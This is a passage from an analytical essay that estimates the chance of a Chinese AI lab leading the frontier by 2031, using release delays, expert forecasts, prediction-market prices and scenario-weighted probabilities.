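Laboratories can also keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release finished models. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capability grows as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

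ChinaTalk adds two months for models held back, which makes the true gap nine months instead of seven. Suppose American laboratories now hold every model for six more months. The released models that Chinese laboratories can learn from will then be six months older. The result depends on the same share f as in the half-speed example.

| How far the delay passes to China | Public gap (months) | True gap (months) |
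|---|---|---|
| Before the extra delay | 7 | 9 |
| Not at all | 1 | 9 |
| About half (f = 0.48) | 4 | 12 |
| Completely | 7 | 15 |

The public gap shrinks just as it does when American progress runs at half speed for a year, but the true gap stays the same or grows. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by arguing more simply that if following American labs saves China about six months, six more months without new American models would set China back roughly as much as the public frontier. The middle case seems the most likely, because research ideas also spread while a model is still private.

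When releases are delayed, American companies therefore lose sales before the country loses its lead. ChinaTalk expects the companies to lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors. Research would suffer more if falling revenue forced them to buy fewer chips. Anthropic has large computing contracts, so it has less room to absorb a fall in revenue than a company without them.

With a seven-month public gap, a Chinese model would become the best on the market if American laboratories lengthened their release delays by more than seven months and Chinese progress did not suffer. If following American models is worth 6.5 months to Chinese laboratories, the added delay would have to exceed 13.5 months. Either is possible if American laboratories decide their strongest models are too dangerous to sell. According to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI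 and Anthropic already believe this about their companies' strongest internal models.

The United States would then still lead overall, even though it had lost the lead among public models. Its private models could even widen the overall lead by helping to build their successors.

Outsiders would find it very hard to tell such a situation from a real Chinese lead, because public indexes cover only the models that testers can access. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories could tell the difference, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. According to thezvi, neither company has yet given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

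## Forecasts, and how to build a probability

Most published forecasts are about something easier or vaguer than a Chinese laboratory leading through its own research by December 2031. The best known is Lin Junyang's 20 percent. Adding up the probabilities of different scenarios gives about a 6 percent chance of a lead by research alone and about a 12 percent chance of a lead by any route. Half of the 6 percent comes from the possibility that China gets far more chips than it has now.

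### What Lin, Yao and Tang expected

News reports differ on which outcome Lin was forecasting. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says he put the odds below 20 percent that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, refers to overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind but does not specify how.

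Lin's 20 percent covers any route to the lead, since neither English translation of the panel contains a condition about breakthroughs. In ChinaTalk's version, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked Lin for the probability that "the leading AI company will be a Chinese one". Lin answered 20 percent and called that "already very optimistic". Geopolitechs translates the exchange in almost the same way. Bloomberg's wording may come from what Lin said just before, when he wondered whether scarcity might force Chinese teams to innovate and called the chance small but real. ChinaTalk cut the discussion to half its length, so it could have left out a condition, but Geopolitechs would have had to leave it out too.

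Lin's 20 percent is too high for a lead by research alone, because it also counts leads that depend on distillation or an American slowdown, and leads that last less than six months. His period ends by January 2031, eleven months before the deadline used here, but at a constant yearly chance the extra time would raise 20 percent only to about 23. The setting probably pushed his answer up. He called it "a dangerous question" and said that nobody is supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion.

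Yao Shunyu of Tencent answered first and was much more hopeful. He thought the probability "quite high", but gave no number. The Decoder reports that he considered three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up, although in the transcripts that period comes from Li's question. Yao attached three conditions:

- China needs enough chip production, which depends on lithography, and better software for its chips.
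- Chinese companies need business customers who will pay, at home or abroad.
- More researchers have to take risks on unproven ideas.

If the three conditions were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, all three would come true 22 percent of the time. Yao did not say all three were strictly necessary, but his optimism may be closer to Lin's caution than it sounds. Yao based his optimism on electric cars and manufacturing, where Chinese companies copied what others had proven and then did it better. That comparison fits fast-following better than leading, because a carmaker can win with a cheaper version of a known product, while a leading model has to do things no other model can.

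Tang Jie of Zhipu gave no probability either. He warned in his keynote that the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed and Chinese successes with open models are little guide to how Chinese models compare with them. The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) then fell until July, which counts against his warning, but the American record of November opened a wide gap again. Zhipu had listed its shares in the week of the speech, so Tang had a commercial reason to sound confident, which makes his warning more credible. However, stressing the gap also helps the case for giving researchers more room to innovate, which Tang wanted from the government, and for more capital and compute, which Li appealed for at the end of the panel.

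### Forecasts without percentages

In April 2026 Epoch AI published one writer's judgement that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. American companies were also building data centres with millions of chips each, which could widen the gap. The writer was much less certain about later years. China might produce more of its own chips, and its latest Five-Year Plan contained hints of a stronger push for advanced AI, but American laboratories might extend their lead by using their better models for research.

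That judgement stops applying sometime between April 2028 and April 2029, which leaves 32 to 44 months before the end of 2031. If it is right, a Chinese lead would most likely have to come in the last three years of the period, when chip supply and American policy are hardest to predict.

Anthropic's essay of May 2026 describes two possible versions of 2028 and gives no probability for either. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, China continues to rely on smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, Washington loosens its controls, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind".

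Anthropic warns in the essay's introduction that China could end up "even overtaking America", but in its detailed bad scenario America is still slightly ahead. Anthropic sells competing models and campaigns for the policies the essay recommends, so it had a strong incentive to make that scenario look bad. The scenario is therefore some evidence that leaks alone would not give China the lead by 2028, but it provides little evidence about 2031.

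In a longer-range forecast, the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged China "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, the date of Beijing's own goal. But the comparison covers investment, regulation, talent and the spread of AI through the economy as well as the models, so China could have the best model without surpassing the United States overall. The forecast also predates every Chinese model of 2026.

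Estimates of the current lag are sometimes mistaken for forecasts. In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). With a lead of that length, the chance of being overtaken could be high or low, depending on whether the lead is shrinking and why.

### Predictions about leaderboards

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American frontier "on a major leaderboard" within a year. Its examples were LMArena, now called Arena, and Artificial Analysis. Before the outcome was known, the report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explained that a win would count only if it covered broad capability rather than a narrow subtask and survived routine updates of the leaderboard.

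Although the prediction had failed by the earlier essay's standard, the review then counted it as a hit because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development leaderboard. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) concedes that this was a lead on one task leaderboard, "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

The review was similarly generous in grading an earlier prediction as a hit. In 2024 it predicted that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 across a range of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 did so by small margins, such as 79.8 to 79.2 percent on the AIME and 49.2 to 48.9 percent on a programming test, but it remained below o1 on the ECI. Of the 69 predictions the review has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partly came true and 23 were misses. None of its nine predictions for 2027 is about a Chinese lead, but one is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal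 the complete weights of a leading laboratory's closed model.

Prediction markets have stricter rules. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 8 cents implies a chance of about 8 percent. Polymarket's contract pays if a Chinese company has the highest score on Arena's overall text leaderboard at any time up to 31 December 2026. It uses the scores without "style control", an adjustment for the effect of an answer's length and formatting on users' votes. Orrery, a site that tracks such contracts, recorded a price of 8 cents on 18 May. Kalshi, a competing market, has a contract on whether a Chinese model will hold first place alone before 2027, and Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* showed 12 percent in early June.

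Both prices predate K3 and reflect few traders. Struct counted 140 traders on the Polymarket contract, with a total volume of about $13,000. Prices of unlikely events can also stay too high because betting against them earns little. In May, a trader who believed the true chance was 4 percent could bet against a Chinese lab taking first place for 92 cents and expect a profit of 4 cents, with the money tied up until December.

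A price has no meaning if nobody trades. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed DeepSeek at 2 cents and an unnamed "Company B" at 50 cents in July, in a contract on which company would have the best model at the end of the year. Neither had any trading volume.

Metaculus, a site that combines its members' forecasts, has asked some easier questions. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* stood at 83 percent among 158 forecasters and resolved as yes. In *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), which closed in January 2025, 14 forecasters estimated how long China would need to match a Western training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their median was 11.6 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 6.6 to 16.1. This question measures a lag in training compute, but a model trained with less compute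 can be just as capable.

The number in each forecast depends heavily on what has to happen and by when.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | China has a frontier AI laboratory | End of 2025 | 83% |
| Lin, in ChinaTalk | The leading AI company is Chinese | Three to five years from January 2026 | 20% |
| Kalshi, in Solflare | A Chinese model is alone in first rank on Arena at any moment | End of 2026 | 12% |
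| Polymarket, in Orrery | A Chinese model has the highest text score on Arena at any moment | End of 2026 | 8% |

### From one leaderboard to a lasting lead

A contract that pays for first place "at any moment" becomes more likely to pay the longer it runs. When Polymarket's December contract had 227 days left and cost 8 cents, a version ending on 30 June, with 43 days left, cost 2 cents, according to Orrery's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*. At a constant daily rate, a 2 percent chance over 43 days becomes 10 percent over 227, so the two prices roughly agree.

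Extending the rate behind the 8 percent price to the five years from December 2026, or 1,826 days, gives

1 − 0.92^(1826/227) ≈ 49 percent

Applying the same method to the Kalshi price gives 68 percent. A trader could therefore have thought a Chinese first place unlikely in 2026 and still have seen at least a 50 percent chance of one by the end of 2031.

If a model that takes first place has an even chance of losing it in each two-month period, it has a one in eight chance of staying there for six months. The 49 percent corresponds to an average of 0.67 Chinese first places in five years, of which 0.08 would last six months, so the chance of at least one lead that long is about 8 percent. The two-month figure is an assumption, but it fits the short runs that models since GPT-4 have had at the top of the ECI. A company that kept replacing its own leading model with a better one, or had made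 a breakthrough, would stay first for longer.

The 8 percent still refers to a single leaderboard based on users' votes. K3 topped Arena's coding board without leading the broader indexes, so requiring a lead on a broad measure lowers the chance again. Excluding leads that depend on distillation, theft or an American slowdown lowers it further.

### Adding up scenarios

Extending a market price assumes that conditions stay the same for five years. Splitting the future into scenarios allows for changes in chip supply and American policy. The probability of a lead by research alone is then

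P = Σ P(scenario) × P(lead by research | scenario)

The scenarios have to cover every possibility without overlapping. Four are enough for a rough estimate:

- **Controls hold.** Chinese laboratories get few foreign chips, and American defences stop most distillation.
- **Leaks.** Washington keeps its restrictions, but Chinese laboratories get round them on a large scale. Futures in which only chips or only models' answers leak belong here too.
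- **Ample compute.** Washington loosens the controls, or Chinese factories catch up.
- **American shock.** An accident or a policy costs the American laboratories a year or more of progress, whatever happens to the chips.

The following numbers are an illustration of the method, and the next two sections replace most of them.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of a lead by research | Contribution (percentage points) |
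|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hold | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| Leaks | 0.35 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| Ample compute | 0.20 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| American shock | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 11.35 |

The result is about 11 percent. Moving 0.10 of probability from leaks to an American shock adds 0.10 × (0.25 − 0.08), or 1.7 percentage points, so even doubling the chance of a shock changes the total only modestly.

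### How likely is each scenario?

The scenario in which leaks continue deserves more weight than the one in which controls hold. At the start of 2026, rented and smuggled chips made up about half of China's compute, and distillation was widespread. The tighter rules and defences of autumn 2026 may change that, but they would have to work for five years, under two presidents, against companies with strong reasons to evade them. Weights of 0.45 for continued leaks and 0.30 for controls that hold seem more reasonable than equal weights.

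Ample compute gets a probability of 0.15, almost all of it from the chance that American policy changes. American policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025, so another reversal before 2031 is quite possible. Beijing would also have to let its companies buy the chips, which it has discouraged. The change would have to come early enough for companies to install the chips and train models on them. If a president took office in January 2029 and relaxed the controls that summer, Chinese laboratories would have about two and a half years.

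Chinese factories are much less likely to supply ample compute by then, since Huawei's chips are projected to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Designing models and chips together might get more out of Chinese hardware. Lin told the Beijing panel that Alibaba's chip team had asked him in 2021 whether models would still be Transformers three years later, because a new chip took that long to develop. He didn't dare commit himself, and he now regrets the missed chance. If development takes as long again, a chip begun in 2027 would arrive in 2030, barely in time.

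In Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), 27 forecasters gave a 71 percent chance that a Chinese company would train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, provided that China trained a frontier model at all. This forecast is less relevant to this scenario than it may sound, because one such model would show that the chips work, but not that China had enough of them to match American research.

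The 0.10 probability of an American shock is a judgement based on little evidence. The interruptions of 2026 lasted weeks, the waiting period that Amodei proposes would cause a delay of a few months, and the present administration opposes a long slowdown. A serious accident or the 2028 election could change that quickly.

### How likely is a lead in each scenario?

Past discoveries give a rough starting point. Epoch AI lists Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models among the field's most notable innovations. Those three alone amount to about one every three years since 2017, though a fuller list would give a higher rate. At the lower rate, we would expect 1.5 more by the middle of 2031. A later discovery would leave little time to build a winning model.

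Chinese laboratories made none of the three. Suppose they make 15 percent of the next ones. That is more than their share of the world's compute and less than their share of the main developers. The chance that they make at least one is

1 − e^(−1.5 × 0.15) ≈ 20 percent

With ample compute, Chinese labs could run more experiments, and a share of 30 percent would raise the result to 36 percent. The discovery must also outweigh the remaining compute deficit. One as valuable as reasoning models would more than offset a fourfold deficit but only just offset a tenfold one. Finally, rivals must fail to catch up for six months. They copied reasoning models faster than that, so a one-in-three chance of this happening is fairly generous.

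| | Controls hold | Leaks | Ample compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory makes a major discovery | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| The discovery outweighs the compute deficit | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| The lead lasts six months | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.7% | 2% | 10% |

The second row is the weakest part of this calculation because nobody knows how large the next discovery will be. The product also leaves out laboratories that lead through good execution without a new paradigm, as Anthropic did in November 2026. This omission matters most when both sides have similar amounts of compute. If unrestricted H200 sales cut the American advantage as far as the Institute for Progress thought possible, several Chinese laboratories would be competing on nearly equal terms.

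People with opposite interests agree that compute is decisive. Yao put chip production first among his conditions. Anthropic argues that China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI if its access to American compute had not been limited. Chan, who doubts that distillation explains Chinese progress, told Congress that if everything came down to compute, the United States would have "the decisive advantage".

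A second correction lowers the probabilities, because a model descended from distilled ones does not count, no matter how original the discovery that put it ahead. With both corrections, reasonable values are 2 percent if controls hold, 4 percent if they leak and 20 percent if compute is ample.

The illustration's 25 percent for an American shock is far too high for a lead by research alone. A Chinese model that comes first only because American laboratories lost a year does not meet the definition. The shock could still help Chinese research indirectly, by sending researchers back to China or prompting Beijing to merge its laboratories, so the estimate here is 5 percent, a little above the figure for leaks.

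A lead by any route is much more likely after a shock. If American laboratories lost a full year and Chinese ones lost nothing, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month Chinese lead. But if Chinese laboratories currently gain 6.5 months by following American models, the Americans would still be just ahead. They would also try to recover within six months. The 35 percent chance also allows for longer shocks. The other figures for a lead by any route also include leads built on distilled models or stolen secrets.

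| Scenario | Weight | Lead by research alone | Lead by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hold | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Leaks | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Ample compute | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| American shock | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Weighted total | | 5.9% | 12.5% |

### Checking the result against the record

Lin's 20 percent is the closest published estimate to compare with the last column. The calculated 12.5 percent is lower, as it should be if 20 percent was "very optimistic" and if a lead has to last to count.

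China has not yet led, but this is only weak evidence against its leading by 2031. American models have been first since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four years ago, and leaks were common for most of that time. If the chance of a Chinese lead were 20 percent in every five years, there would still be about an 85 percent chance of seeing none since GPT-4. The record so far therefore barely helps us tell a 20 percent chance from a 5 percent one.

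ECI scores provide a check that does not use the scenarios. To stay first for six months with one model, a Chinese laboratory would have to close a typical gap of 8 points and then get about 7 points ahead. It would therefore have to gain about 15 points on American models in five years, or about 3 a year. Depending on the starting date, Chinese models have recently improved anywhere from 1 point a year slower to 4 points a year faster than American ones.

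Suppose the difference in any one year is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. If the years are independent, the five-year average has a standard deviation of

4 / √5 ≈ 1.8 points

and it reaches 3 points about 5 percent of the time. But the years are probably not independent, because a change in chip policy affects all the years that follow. With a standard deviation of 3 points for the five-year average, the chance is 16 percent. The 12.5 percent from the scenarios lies between these values. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, since the spread comes from very short trends.

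### Which input matters most

The next table changes one number at a time. When a scenario's weight changes, the weight of leaks changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Range tried | Lead by research alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lead with ample compute | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.7% to 8.9% |
| Weight of ample compute | 0.05 to 0.30 | 4.3% to 8.3% |
| Chance of a lead with leaks | 0.01 to 0.10 | 4.6% to 8.6% |
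| Weight of controls that hold | 0.50 to 0.10 | 5.5% to 6.3% |
| Weight of an American shock | 0.05 to 0.30 | 5.9% to 6.1% |

The ample-compute scenario affects the total most. Changing both of that scenario's inputs together moves the total from under 4 percent to about 14 percent. The chance of a lead if controls leak has the next largest effect, because that scenario has almost half the weight. Whether the present controls hold or leak makes little difference to the chance of a lead through research alone, since even leaky controls leave Chinese laboratories with far less compute than American ones.

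The order changes for a lead by any route, where increasing the weight of an American shock from 0.05 to 0.30 raises the total from 11 to 18 percent. Someone who expects Washington to stop American laboratories for a year should therefore think a Chinese lead much more likely, but should hardly change their view of what Chinese research can achieve.
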